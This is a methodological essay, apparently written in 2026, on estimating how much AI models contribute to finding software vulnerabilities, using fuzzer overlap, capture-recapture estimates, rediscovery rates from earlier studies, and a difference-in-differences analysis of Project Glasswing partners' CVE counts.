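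Chance alone can produce low overlap. If a tool has a 40% chance of finding each bug in one run, two runs of that tool will share 16% of the bugs and find 64% between them. The overlap is then 16/64, or 25%, the same as between Fuzzilli and Big Sleep. An assessor should run each tool twice and measure the overlap between the two runs. If a fuzzer overlaps with a model about as much as with its own second run, the two methods may be finding the same kinds of bug.

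### Estimating how many bugs both tools missed

Overlap can also help estimate how many bugs exist in total. Ecologists use the method to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and later make a second catch. If the second catch includes a third of the marked fish, it probably includes about a third of all the fish. With n₁ animals in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated total is

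N = n₁ × n₂ / m

For V8, n₁ is Fuzzilli's 37 vulnerabilities and n₂ is Big Sleep's 45. Groß does not specify in the summary what the overlap is a percentage of, so the table shows m for three possibilities, rounded to whole bugs.

| Overlap as a share of | m at 25% | Estimated total | m at 60% | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct bugs that either tool found | 16 | 104 | 31 | 54 |
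| Fuzzilli's 37 | 9 | 185 | 22 | 76 |
| Big Sleep's 45 | 11 | 151 | 27 | 62 |

The calculations below define overlap, as is usual, as the share of all distinct bugs that both tools found. At 25% overlap, the tools found 66 distinct bugs (37 + 45 − 16) out of an estimated 104, so both missed about 38. Because the counts are small, chance alone could move the estimated total to between about 75 and 130.

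The estimate of 54 at 60% overlap cannot be right if the tools had already found 66 different bugs. The error comes from combining an experimental overlap with production counts. If engineers fixed some bugs before the second tool could find them, the production counts of 37 for Fuzzilli and 45 for Big Sleep are too low as well. If both tools could have found 60% of the 66 bugs, they would have shared 40, which is 24 more than the 16 they shared in production. Taking those 24 from the bugs each tool found alone, in proportion, raises Fuzzilli's count to 51 and Big Sleep's to 55. The estimated total is 51 × 55 / 40, or about 70, so both tools would have missed only about 4.

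The same correction changes how much credit Big Sleep deserves. In production, 29 of its 45 vulnerabilities were missing from Fuzzilli's list. After the correction, Fuzzilli could eventually have found 14 of those 29, so Big Sleep's contribution to those 14 was finding them sooner. With Fuzzilli as the baseline, Big Sleep was therefore necessary for between 15 and 29 of the 45, or 33% to 64%.

All of these totals assume that the tools are independent, meaning that Big Sleep is equally likely to find a bug whether or not Fuzzilli finds it. Two invented examples, each with 100 real bugs, show what happens when this assumption is false.

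In a hypothetical program with 100 bugs, half are easy to find and half are hard. Two tools each find 80% of the easy bugs and 10% of the hard ones, so each finds 45. They share 32.5 on average, mostly easy ones. The capture-recapture formula estimates the total as 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62 bugs, far below the actual 100.

In the other, the tools specialise. The fuzzer finds 80% of the memory errors and 10% of the logic bugs, and the model does the reverse. Each again finds 45 bugs, but they share only 8 on average. The formula gives 253, which is far too many.

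Counting each kind of bug separately solves the problem in the specialised example. Among the 50 memory errors, the fuzzer finds 40, the model finds 5 and both find 4, which gives the correct total of 40 × 5 / 4 = 50. Correcting for difficulty is harder, because nobody knows in advance which of the missing bugs are hard to find.

Several of these biases probably affect the V8 estimates. Quick fixes reduce the recorded overlap, which inflates the estimate of 104. If both tools tend to find the easy bugs, that lowers both the 70 and the 104. The totals also leave out bugs that neither tool could detect. The formula assumes a fixed set of bugs, but V8's engineers add and remove bugs every week. The totals are best read as rough estimates of how many bugs tools like these could have found in six months, not of how many vulnerabilities V8 contains.

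### When AI writes the fuzz target

In some discoveries, a language model writes the fuzz target and an ordinary fuzzer triggers the bug. One example is CVE-2024-9143, a vulnerability in the OpenSSL encryption library. Google reported it to OpenSSL in September 2024 as one of 26 vulnerabilities found with targets that AI had written or improved. The model drafted each target, fixed compilation errors, ran it briefly to correct obvious mistakes, and sorted the resulting crashes, while the fuzzer supplied the inputs.

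Böhme and Falk's rule applies to one fuzzer with a fixed set-up, and a new target can again expose bugs that are easy to find. Google reports that the affected projects had already received hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. AI-written targets reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

New targets can expose vulnerabilities even where coverage is already good. One function in cJSON, a library for reading JSON data, already had a human-written target, but an AI-written target exposed a new vulnerability in the same function. Google explains that a program can run the same lines in different states depending on its settings.

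How much the AI contributed to the OpenSSL discovery depends heavily on the baseline. Google believes that the bug had been there for about two decades and that the existing human-written targets could not have found it. Compared with those targets, the AI made the whole discovery possible. But if an engineer had written a new target for the same code, the same fuzzer might have found the bug just as quickly. In that case, the AI saved the time needed to write the target, which could be a few hours. It is harder to know whether an engineer would have written one, but twenty years without a suitable target suggests that the wait could have been long.

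Software that writes fuzz targets without a language model is another baseline. *A Case Study on Automated Fuzz Target Generation for Large Codebases* (2019) describes a fully automatic method that found about twenty times as many bugs as a single hand-written target, with less work for the developers. Most of the bugs appeared soon after each target started running. A fair test of AI-written targets would therefore run the same fuzzer for the same time on

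- the project's existing targets
- targets from a generator without a language model
- targets that an engineer wrote in a fixed number of hours
- the AI's targets.

The assessor should also check that each crash can happen in real use. An automatically written target may call a function in a way the actual program never does, and the resulting crash is a false alarm.

Recording only which program reported the crash would credit the OpenSSL bug entirely to the fuzzer. Listing such bugs in a separate category is more accurate, because finding them required both the new target and the fuzzer. This category is likely to grow. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national computer emergency team, is developing fuzzlab, an experimental system that combines fuzzers with a language model. An operator runs one command with a project's name and source code location, and fuzzlab produces a final report.

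Google's *chrome stronger with every update* mentions that Chrome's security team has used language models since 2023 to make its fuzzing reach more code. A bug that a Chrome fuzzer finds today may therefore be partly due to AI, even if no model read the faulty code. Before treating a project's fuzzing results as a baseline without AI, an assessor needs to find out whether AI helped write the fuzz targets, starting files or dictionaries.

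## Estimating how soon someone else would have found them

Besides fuzzers, auditors, bounty hunters, the vendor's own staff and other teams with AI were searching and might have found the bug. No experiment can show when they would have found it if the AI had not, but an assessor can study rediscoveries, cases in which a second party independently found the same vulnerability. The frequency and timing of rediscoveries can be used to estimate S(T), the chance that a bug would still be unfound at time T.

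### A constant yearly rate

The simplest model assumes that somebody is equally likely to find the bug on any day that it remains unfound. If r is the yearly rate of discovery, the chance that somebody finds the bug within T years is

1 − e^(−rT)

and S(T) is e^(−rT). At a rate of 0.3 per year, the chance is 26% within one year and 78% within five.

To estimate r, an assessor divides the number of rediscoveries by the total time in which one could have come to light:

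r = rediscoveries / total years of observation

Suppose a vendor takes three months to fix each of 40 reported bugs, and in that time other people independently report 3 of them. Forty bugs over a quarter of a year is about 10 bug-years, so r is about 0.3 rediscoveries per bug-year. Dividing 3 by 40 gives 7.5%, but that is the chance of rediscovery within three months, not within a year. With so few rediscoveries, r could plausibly be from 0.06 to 0.88, which puts the chance of rediscovery within a year between 6% and 58%.

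### Why an old bug is probably a hard one

A single discovery rate cannot be right for every bug. Suppose a project's programmers introduce 1,000 bugs, of which 900 are easy to find, with a discovery rate of 0.3 per year, and 100 are hard, with a rate of 0.01. On average, somebody finds 23% of the bugs in the first year. After 27 years, fewer than one of the easy bugs and about 76 of the hard ones remain. A bug that has survived that long is almost certainly a hard one, so the chance that somebody finds it in the next year is about 1%.

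The OpenBSD bug that Anthropic showcased had survived for 27 years. At these invented rates, it would have had a 95% chance of lasting another five years.

Real bugs do not fall neatly into two groups. A more general model lets the rates among new bugs follow a gamma distribution, a standard curve for quantities that can't be negative, with shape a and average a/b. The chance that a bug already A years old stays unfound for another T years is then

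((b + A) / (b + A + T))^a

With a = 1 and b = 5, a new bug has a 50% chance of remaining undiscovered for 5 years, and a 27-year-old bug has a 50% chance of remaining undiscovered for another 32.

Both models assume that people searched equally hard throughout the 27 years. Ozment (2005) explains in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* that models of this kind need a measure of time that reflects effort, because calendar time is a poor measure of how many people were looking. If nobody opened the file during those 27 years, the bug's survival is weak evidence that it is hard to find.

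They also assume that the assessor did not pick the bug because of its age. At a constant discovery rate of 0.1 per year, about 67 of every 1,000 bugs would go unfound for 27 years by luck, even if they were no harder to find than the rest. A company that announces the oldest of several thousand findings may well be showing one of these, so the ages of the whole batch are better evidence than the age of one bug.

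### What changes when others have similar AI

The most doubtful assumption is that future searches will resemble past ones. A bug that survived 27 years of audits and fuzzing is hard for auditors and fuzzers to find, but a language model may find it easily. Ozment notes that a new search technique can cause a sudden rise in discoveries, which violates the statistical models' assumption that the intervals between discoveries are independent.

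For the period after a new model appears, a better estimate starts from the number of searches. The formula for repeated runs also works for rival teams. If n teams each search the code once a year with a chance q of finding the bug, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With four searches and a 20% chance each, that is 59%. The 27-year-old bug from the example had a 1% chance under the older methods, so its discovery was almost certainly at least a year earlier than it would have been without AI. If the comparison is instead with a world in which four other teams have similar AI, the chance that it was at least a year early is only 41%, although the bug's age is the same.

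Unit 42's test of several models on the same 14 projects gives a rough idea of q. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) reports that the most productive model found 235 confirmed vulnerabilities, 185 of which no other model found. At least one other model also found the remaining 50, or 21%. For the least productive model, the overlap was 46 of 139, or 33%. These percentages count a match with any of the other models, so a single rival search would probably find a smaller share, though a rival who ran a model repeatedly might find more.

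The formula also treats the searches as independent. If the teams use the same model and similar prompts, they will tend to find and miss the same bugs, so four searches may find little more than one would. An assessor should try several values of q and n.

Even before AI, a bug could go unnoticed for years and then be found twice within days. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports that Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about three years before Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other. At a constant rate of one discovery every three years, the chance of a second discovery within a week of the first is about 0.6%. Among thousands of bugs, a few such cases would happen by chance. But something may also have led both teams to the same code, in which case the years without a discovery were a poor guide to how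 soon a second finder would appear.

The PHP flaws of 2026 may be a similar case, but they are weak evidence of rediscovery because accounts conflict on what Calif and Wiz each found.

LWN's *Firefox* (2026) includes Mozilla's statement that it had seen no AI-found Firefox bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This doesn't establish how soon a researcher would have found the bugs. Mozilla also describes such researchers as scarce and their work as slow, which suggests that some of the bugs would have gone unfound for a long time without AI.

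### Four studies from before AI

Researchers first debated rediscovery when they disagreed about whether looking for vulnerabilities did any good. In 2004, Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* argued that it did little. As Ozment summarises the argument, software contains so many flaws that an attacker will rarely find the same one as a well-meaning researcher, so publishing a flaw mostly tells attackers about something they would not have found themselves.

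Rescorla's evidence included 1,391 vulnerabilities found between 1997 and 2002. The more optimistic of two fitted curves gave them a half-life of about 2.5 years. If the rate is constant, that half-life implies a rate of ln 2 / 2.5, or 0.28 per year. Somebody would then find 24% of the flaws within a year, which is too many to treat rediscovery as negligible. But the list contains only flaws found by 2002, so the half-life of all flaws, including those still hidden, was probably longer. The dates in the database could also be wrong by several months.

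Ozment counted the Microsoft security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 that credited more than one finder. Herr and colleagues give his result as just under 8% in one place and 6.84% in another. Some of the credited finders may have worked together, which would make the figure too high. But anyone who found the flaw after the bulletin came out had no reason to report it, which would make the figure too low.

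In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits (programs that attack a vulnerability) from a secretive private research group. The group built them between 2002 and 2016 for flaws that were not public at the time. For 127 of the exploits, Ablon and Bogart could estimate how long it took someone else to find and publish the flaw. The average was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8.

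An average of 6.9 years corresponds to a constant rate of 0.145 per year, or a 13.5% chance of discovery within a year. At that rate, a quarter of the flaws would be public after 2.0 years and three quarters after 9.6. Ablon and Bogart estimate 1.5 and 9.5 years without assuming a constant rate, so the constant rate fits the data fairly well. The first quarter would be expected to become public sooner if some flaws were easier to find than others, but with so few exploits the difference may be chance.

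The same study is better known for a lower number, 5.76% a year. To get it, Ablon and Bogart imagined an organisation that clears the public flaws out of its stockpile at regular intervals, and took the median across intervals of the share that had become public. The median was 0.87% for 90-day intervals and zero for 30-day intervals, because most months passed without a discovery, not because there was no risk. The stockpile calculation also included flaws that the other analysis left out, such as those that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. An assessor who needs a probability for one bug should start from the average survival time, not from these medians.

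Herr and colleagues used public and internal bug trackers to count how often a second party reported a vulnerability before the fix came out. Most of the vulnerabilities they examined were of high or critical severity.

| Software | Vulnerabilities | With a second report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
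| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Herr and colleagues conclude that people rediscover between 10.8% and 21.9% of vulnerabilities within a year. For Chrome, the share was 6.9% after one month, 9.5% after three months and 10.2% after a year. The share levels off partly because hardly anyone reports a bug after Google has fixed it. If the bugs had stayed unfixed and people had kept rediscovering them at the first month's rate, the share would have reached 58% after a year. That is probably too high, because people find the easy bugs first. The chance of someone rediscovering an unfixed Chrome bug within a year was therefore probably between 10% and 58%.

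The OpenSSL result shows that the raw share of flaws rediscovered can be badly misleading. Someone affiliated with the project told the researchers that open-source projects may fix a flaw in as little as seven days. If OpenSSL had fixed all 57 flaws that quickly, they would have been open to rediscovery for a combined 57 weeks. Two rediscoveries in that time would mean a rate of about 1.8 per flaw per year, or an 84% chance that a given flaw would be rediscovered within a year. OpenSSL could then have had the fastest rediscovery of any project despite having the lowest share. Two cases are far too few to establish that, and the plausible range for the one-year chance runs from about 20% to nearly 100%. OpenSSL's records also credit only one of Heartbleed's two finders, so the true number of rediscoveries was at least three.

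The table puts the four studies side by side.

| Study | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rescorla | Time until anyone finds a flaw, among flaws eventually found | Half-life of about 2.5 years at best |
| Ozment | Microsoft bulletins with more than one credited finder | About 7% to 8% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Time until a privately known flaw becomes public | 6.9 years on average |
| Herr and colleagues | Second reports before a fix | 12.7% |

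Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of bugs and finders. Ablon and Bogart studied exploits from specialists who wanted flaws that would stay secret, and they counted only public discoveries. Herr and colleagues counted a bug as rediscovered if any two parties, including the vendor's own staff, reported it to the vendor. The rate also varies with severity. In figures that the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues, 16.9% of bugs in the most severe of five tiers had duplicates, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two.

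The rediscovery rate also depends on who counts as a second party. In the first version of their study, Herr and colleagues mistakenly included repeated reports from Google's own fuzzing system and from the same person. Correcting the data lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. Likewise, two reports from one company's AI system are not a rediscovery. If two companies using the same model report the same bug, that is a rediscovery, but it doesn't show that anyone without the model would have found the bug.

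### Duplicate reports in 2025 and 2026

Duplicate reports should become more common as AI makes searching for bugs cheaper. *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* (Chaliasos, 2026), a post by the security company zkSecurity, describes bug bounties filling with valuable findings, duplicates and worthless AI reports. It gives no figures for duplicates to compare with Bugcrowd's rates from before 2018.

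The share of duplicate reports can rise simply because people send more reports, even if bugs have not become easier to find. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, all equally easy to find. If people send 20 valid reports at random, about 9% will repeat an earlier one. If they send 100, about 37% will. The increase still implies a shorter lead time, because more people are looking for any given bug. Some projects have also closed their bounties because they were receiving too many reports. Their records will then show fewer duplicates, even if people are searching harder.

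Of the Linux flaws that OpenAI's agents attacked, 38% were apparently already public when the company finished its analysis. That is three times the overall share that Herr and colleagues found, but it includes flaws that were public before the run began, so it isn't a yearly rate. A yearly rate could be calculated from the dates of the public discussions. For example, if 5% of the flaws that were unknown at the start became public during the ten days, and that pace continued, 85% of them would be public within a year.

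Unit 42's NOVA offers a much larger sample. In two months, it searched 3,915 open-source projects and produced 14,090 findings that passed its own validation. Zou reports that only 85 of them, or 0.6%, matched vulnerabilities in public sources. Most of those 85 appeared there two to eight weeks after NOVA found them. If the average finding was one to two months old when Unit 42 checked, 0.6% corresponds to roughly 4% to 7% a year. That is close to Ablon and Bogart's lower figure, which suggests that rediscovery may still be rare.

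The true rate may be higher for several reasons. Another team may find a bug weeks or months before anyone publishes it. The PHP fix, for example, took ten weeks, longer than the delay for most of NOVA's matches. Any false alarms among the 14,090 also lower the measured rate, because nobody can rediscover a bug that doesn't exist. The total may also include 4,141 cases in which a program only used a package with a flaw. Leaving those out would reduce the total to just under 10,000 and raise the share of matches to about 0.9%. The true rate could also be lower, because some of the 85 matches may have been public before NOVA found them and so wouldn't count as rediscoveries.

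The rate probably also varies widely between projects. Four of NOVA's six groups of programming languages contained 82 projects but produced 57% of the findings, an average of 97 per project, while the JavaScript and TypeScript projects averaged 1.3. More people are likely to search a large web application than a small package, so the average rate of 0.6% may not be accurate for either.

A study that lasts a few months can't detect a delay of a year, so the delay of two to eight weeks reflects only the fast cases, not the usual time to rediscovery. Ablon and Bogart give a similar warning about their own data, in which many of the flaws that became public did so within the first year.

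Zou takes the matches as a sign that many organisations are now scanning open-source software. The dates suggest that others were searching the same projects, but not that they were using AI. Outsiders can't investigate further because, as Help Net Security points out, Unit 42 named no affected project, published no CVE and did not say when it reported the flaws to maintainers. Checking the same findings again after a year would give a much better estimate. Unit 42 could post hashes of its findings, as Anthropic does, which would make that check possible without exposing anyone.

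### Counting who finds the bugs in one project

The assessor can avoid the differences between projects by counting who found each bug in a single codebase, year by year. OpenSSL and curl suit this approach because both publish an advisory for each vulnerability and credit the people who reported it. The assessor sorts the finders into people, older tools such as fuzzers, and AI.

The invented counts below show why the AI column alone is not the answer.

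| Year | People | Older tools | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| 3, with AI | 6 | 3 | 15 | 24 |

AI found 15 bugs in the third year, but the total rose by only 11, from an average of 13 in earlier years to 24. People and older tools found 4 fewer than before. Either AI found some bugs before they could, or some of the people switched to using AI. Either way, the best estimate of AI's contribution that year is 11 bugs, not 15. Yearly counts this small vary a lot by chance, so the true increase could be from about 0 to 22. More years of data would narrow the range.

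The choice of earlier years also matters. Herr and colleagues counted 85 OpenSSL vulnerabilities of all severities between the disclosure of Heartbleed in April 2014 and the end of 2016, or about 31 a year. These were found without language models, at a time when Heartbleed had presumably drawn many people to the code. Recent AI finds will look like a larger increase when compared with a quiet period just before them than when compared with 2014 to 2016. Ideally, the comparison would also adjust for how many people were searching and how much new code the project added.

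AISLE's claim to have found all 12 vulnerabilities in one OpenSSL release needs a similar check. It should be checked against the project's advisory, because AISLE did not write the credits there. For each CVE, the assessor should note whether the advisory credits AISLE's researchers and whether it credits anyone else. According to Herr and colleagues, OpenSSL's older records put "and" between the names of finders who had worked together and "&" between those who had found the flaw independently. An assessor would have to ask the project whether it still follows that convention. The advisory can confirm who reported a flaw, but the evidence that AI discovered it comes from AISLE.

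Even a confirmed 12 out of 12 would not mean that nobody else can find bugs in OpenSSL. If the 12 were a random sample of OpenSSL discoveries, other finders could still account for up to 22% of all discoveries, at 95% confidence. But the 12 are not a random sample, because a team that reports a batch of flaws together can fill a whole release. Counting all releases over a year or more would be fairer. The credits also show only who came first. When AISLE apparently beat Anthropic to an OpenSSL flaw, it was ahead of another team with AI.

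The count should also include bugs that the AI missed. To identify them, the assessor checks whether each bug that people found after the AI's search was already in the version the AI examined. Suppose an AI search in March finds 12 bugs, and people find 6 more over the next year. If 4 of those 6 were already in the code in March, the AI found 12 of the 16 known bugs, or 75%. That percentage falls if people later find more bugs that were in the code in March. Chaliasos reports that zkSecurity's AI tools missed bugs in cryptographic software that the company found later, but doesn't say how many.

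## Measuring the change across whole companies

The advisories for one project can show who found each bug, but not how many bugs the project would have disclosed if nobody had used AI. A before-and-after comparison can't show that either, because other things may have changed at the same time. For example, the 563% rise in Chrome's CVEs that VulnCheck reported may partly reflect new code, extra staff or a change in how Google issues CVEs. Economists often handle such problems with difference-in-differences, which adds a second group of companies that did not receive the AI. The assessor then compares how much each group changed.

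The table gives invented averages for CVEs per company per month.

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that received the AI | 20 | 50 | 2.5 times |
| Companies that did not | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |

The first group rose from 20 to 50 CVEs a month with the AI, while the second rose from 10 to 15 without it. If the first group would otherwise have grown at the second group's rate, it would have reached 30 CVEs a month, so the AI added 20, or 67% more than the group would have had without it. If the first group would instead have gained the same number of CVEs as the second, it would have reached 25, so the AI added 25. The assessor should decide whether to compare growth rates or the number of CVEs gained before seeing the results. Growth rates usually suit companies of very different sizes.

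Both versions assume that the groups would have changed in the same way without the AI. Nobody can observe that, but an assessor can check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier months, and whether the method finds a false effect at a date when nothing happened.

### Thirteen companies with early access

Project Glasswing created two such groups, though not as an experiment. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic named twelve launch partners with access to Claude Mythos Preview, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name at the time, also had access from the start. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined, and Anthropic added about 150 more organisations on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Companies controlled from China could not join because Anthropic's terms bar them from all its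 models.

Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used this gap in access in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a November 2026 preprint. His main analysis has five steps.

1. He collected the 176,384 CVEs published from January 2024 to October 2026, and added 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database.
2. He assigned each flaw to the company whose product it affects, whoever found it. A flaw that Google's researchers find in Windows counts for Microsoft.
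3. He counted the flaws per month, from October 2025 to September 2026, for the 12 launch partners and IBM and for 267 Chinese companies, such as Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda.
4. He took the logarithm of one plus each count, which turns the comparison into one of growth rates and keeps the months without any flaws.
5. He estimated how much more the 13 companies grew than the Chinese ones.

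The equation behind the last step is

log(1 + N) = company's usual level + month's common change + β × access + chance variation

where N is a company's count in a month, and "access" is 1 once the company has Mythos Preview and 0 before. The estimate of β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, the 13 companies disclosed roughly 120% more than they would have at the Chinese companies' growth rate. They had averaged 29 flaws a month before the launch, so Mosk puts the increase at about 36 per company per month, or roughly 470 for all 13.

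The sample has only 13 companies, and they differ a lot from each other. A test that relies only on the variation among them gives a 95% range for β of 0.34 to 1.23, which is an increase of 40% to 242%, or about 12 to 73 more flaws per company per month. One of the twelve methods Mosk tried gave a range that includes zero. The same row of his table lists a p-value of zero, which contradicts that range, so a reviewer should ask him about it.

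High-impact flaws rose by about 150%, or 23 per company per month. Mosk counts a flaw as high-impact if its potential damage is above the median for all CVEs, a fairly low threshold. Memory errors rose by 90% and all other flaws by 116%, a difference well within the margin of error. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, roughly doubled. Better fuzzing could have found some of the extra memory errors, but it could hardly have found the extra flaws that automatic tests can't confirm.

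### Why 36 may be too low

The averages in Mosk's appendix allow a simpler calculation, which gives a much larger number.

| Flaws per month | Six months before | Six months after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 13 companies | 29.2 | 115.5 | 3.96 times |
| All Chinese companies together | 157 | 193 | 1.23 times |

If the average of the 13 had grown at the Chinese growth rate, it would have reached about 36 flaws a month. It reached 115.5, about 80 more.

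The two results differ mainly because Mosk's equation gives each company the same weight. Microsoft and Google together account for about two thirds of the flaws after the launch. Microsoft's monthly count rose about 4.5 times and Google's 6.3 times, while the Linux Foundation's fell by about a third and the bank JPMorganChase had no CVEs. The 120% is therefore an average over very uneven companies, and the 36 comes from applying it to a company of average size. The 120% is the better starting point for estimating what access does for one more company, but the larger figure is the one to use for the number of extra flaws disclosed, although it mostly describes Microsoft and Google.

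Adding one to each count causes a smaller problem. A company that goes from 1 flaw to 2 has doubled its count, but adding one turns this into a rise from 2 to 3, or 50%. Most of the Chinese companies publish nothing in a typical month, so the equation understates their growth, and an industry-wide rise would look partly like an effect of Mythos. The error can't be very large, since the Chinese total rose only 23%. When Mosk limits the comparison to 27 larger Chinese companies, the estimate falls to about 90%.

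The table converts his main alternatives into percentages. The ranges are ordinary 95% intervals, which may be too narrow with so few companies.

| Version | Estimated increase | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 120% | 46% to 228% |
| Plain counts, so that large companies weigh more | 211% | 75% to 454% |
| The 13 companies may have their own long-run trend | 99% | 32% to 199% |
| Separate effect for Claude Opus 4.6 from February | 63% | 3% to 158% |
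| Compared with 26 large non-Chinese companies, to May only | 40% | −5% to 107% |
| Pretend launch in April 2025 | −3% | −21% to 18% |

The test using a pretend launch showed no effect, as it should. The other rows all point to an increase, but its size varies by a factor of five.

### Where the outside researchers went

Companies also learn of flaws from outside researchers, many of whom work for bounties. If a company's staff use AI to find those flaws first, the outsiders may search elsewhere. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw published in 2024, and compared those who had worked mostly on the 13 companies' code with the rest.

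After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the 13 companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than the comparison predicts, with a 95% range of 7% to 80%. They reported about 2.4 times as many in other non-Chinese companies' code, and were as likely as before to be active in a given month. Part of the 57% shortfall may reflect an earlier trend, because their reports about the 13 companies were already drifting down during 2025.

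An invented example shows how such moves affect the estimate. Company A receives an AI system and company B does not.

| Flaws per month | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by own staff | 4 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Found by outsiders | 16 | 10 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 20 | 44 | 20 | 26 |

Suppose company A receives the AI and company B does not. A's staff then find 30 more flaws, while outsiders find 6 fewer in A's code and 6 more in B's. A's total rises by 24, which already accounts for the lost outside reports because the total includes every finder. Difference-in-differences subtracts B's gain of 6 and gives 18. This is too low for company A, since B's gain happened only because A received the AI. Across both companies, the AI added 30 discoveries.

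In Mosk's data this error is probably small. Outside researchers' finds in Chinese products rose from 113 to 142 a month. If displaced researchers made all 29 extra finds, the Chinese total would have grown by 4% instead of 23% without those finds. The simple calculation would then give an increase of 85 flaws per company instead of 80.

A more serious problem is that outsiders reported many more flaws in the 13 companies' products too.

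| Flaws per company per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the company's own staff | 3.9 | 31.9 |
| Found by outside organisations | 7.0 | 21.2 |
| Found by unaffiliated individuals | 10.9 | 32.8 |
| Finder unknown | 7.3 | 29.7 |

This does not contradict the 57%, which compares established researchers with each other. The number of flaws found only by people who had no credit in 2024 quadrupled. Some of the outside organisations had Mythos Preview, since Anthropic counts as an outsider when it finds a flaw in Apple's software. Unaffiliated individuals presumably did not have it, yet their reports about the 13 companies rose 75% relative to their reports about Chinese companies.

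Something besides access to Mythos must therefore have drawn people to these products. Public AI models are a likely cause, because they make searching easier and large American companies pay well for results. A cautious assessor would credit Glasswing only with the rise in flaws found by the companies' own staff. That rise is about 28 per company per month, or 35 if flaws listed without credit count as the company's own finds. Even this rise may include flaws that outsiders would have reported later.

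### Is the comparison fair?

Anthropic chose partners whose software much of the world depends on, and such companies may have been expanding their security work anyway. Mosk finds no clear divergence before the launch, but his monthly estimates for that period, which range from −0.48 to 0.03 on the log scale, are noisy enough to hide a moderate trend.

Checking earlier months cannot detect a cause that began at the same time as access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Its May update describes instructions and a scaffold that it and its partners had built for Mythos, and the partners also shared methods with each other. They presumably assigned more engineers to the work. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and started a similar programme on 7 May, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a public dataset from an AI research organisation. Mosk's result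 is the effect of joining Glasswing in spring 2026, including everything that came with it. Separating the model's share would require an ablation inside one of the companies.

March 2026 is hard to classify because several partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before the announcement. Mosk counts March as a month without access in his main estimate, which raises the baseline and lowers the result. Leaving March out would raise the estimate from 120% to roughly 130–150%, judging by his monthly figures.

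Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because Chinese companies could not use that model either. When Mosk estimates a separate effect for the period from February, the estimate for Mythos falls to 63%. This doesn't fully separate the two models' effects, because some of what he assigns to Opus in March was probably due to early access to Mythos.

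The Chinese companies also had AI, including DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, Claude Opus 4.8 (then Anthropic's best public model) 38.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7, and Mythos Preview 57.2. Mosk therefore measures the effect of access to Mythos compared with weaker AI. The effect compared with no AI is presumably larger, but how much larger can't be estimated from his data. The effect compared with the best public models is presumably smaller than 120%, because those models were better than the Chinese ones. The 63% is a better starting point for estimating that effect, as is the 40% from the comparison with large non-Chinese companies.

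The 40% estimate has two weaknesses. It covers only two months after the launch, when the estimate against Chinese companies was also much lower than it later became. Mosk's comparison group, 26 companies classed as having no access to the model, also includes at least one that had it. Anthropic's update lists Cloudflare, which is in that group, among the partners' successes, with 2,000 bugs found. Other unnamed partners may also be in the group, which would make the 40% too low.

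Disclosures can undercount discoveries, and Cloudflare is an extreme case. Mosk lists no Cloudflare CVEs for April and May and only about five for the next four months. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports from Google's threat researchers that cloud companies routinely repair flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE, which is a likely reason for the low count. For the partners as a whole, Anthropic reported more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, compared with Mosk's 470 extra disclosures a month.

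A disclosure count can also rise because a company clears a backlog of old reports. Mosk tested for this by measuring the time between reserving a CVE number and publishing its record. The number of flaws published after more than 90 days did not increase, while the number published sooner did, and the median wait fell from 75 days to 22. This makes a backlog unlikely, although a company may reserve a number only once its fix is ready, in which case the wait would not show how old the report was. The companies also fixed flaws reported by outsiders about as quickly as before. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%, but only for flaws that the companies had fixed and disclosed.

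Labels are a poor substitute for this kind of count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, while Mosk's main estimate implies about 2,800 extra disclosures in six months, many of them probably unlabelled. Much of VulnCheck's criticism concerns Anthropic's separate search of open-source projects, where volunteers have to deal with the reports. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) says that curl's maintainer checked 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. This criticism of the open-source search is fair, but it has little bearing on Microsoft's search of its own code.

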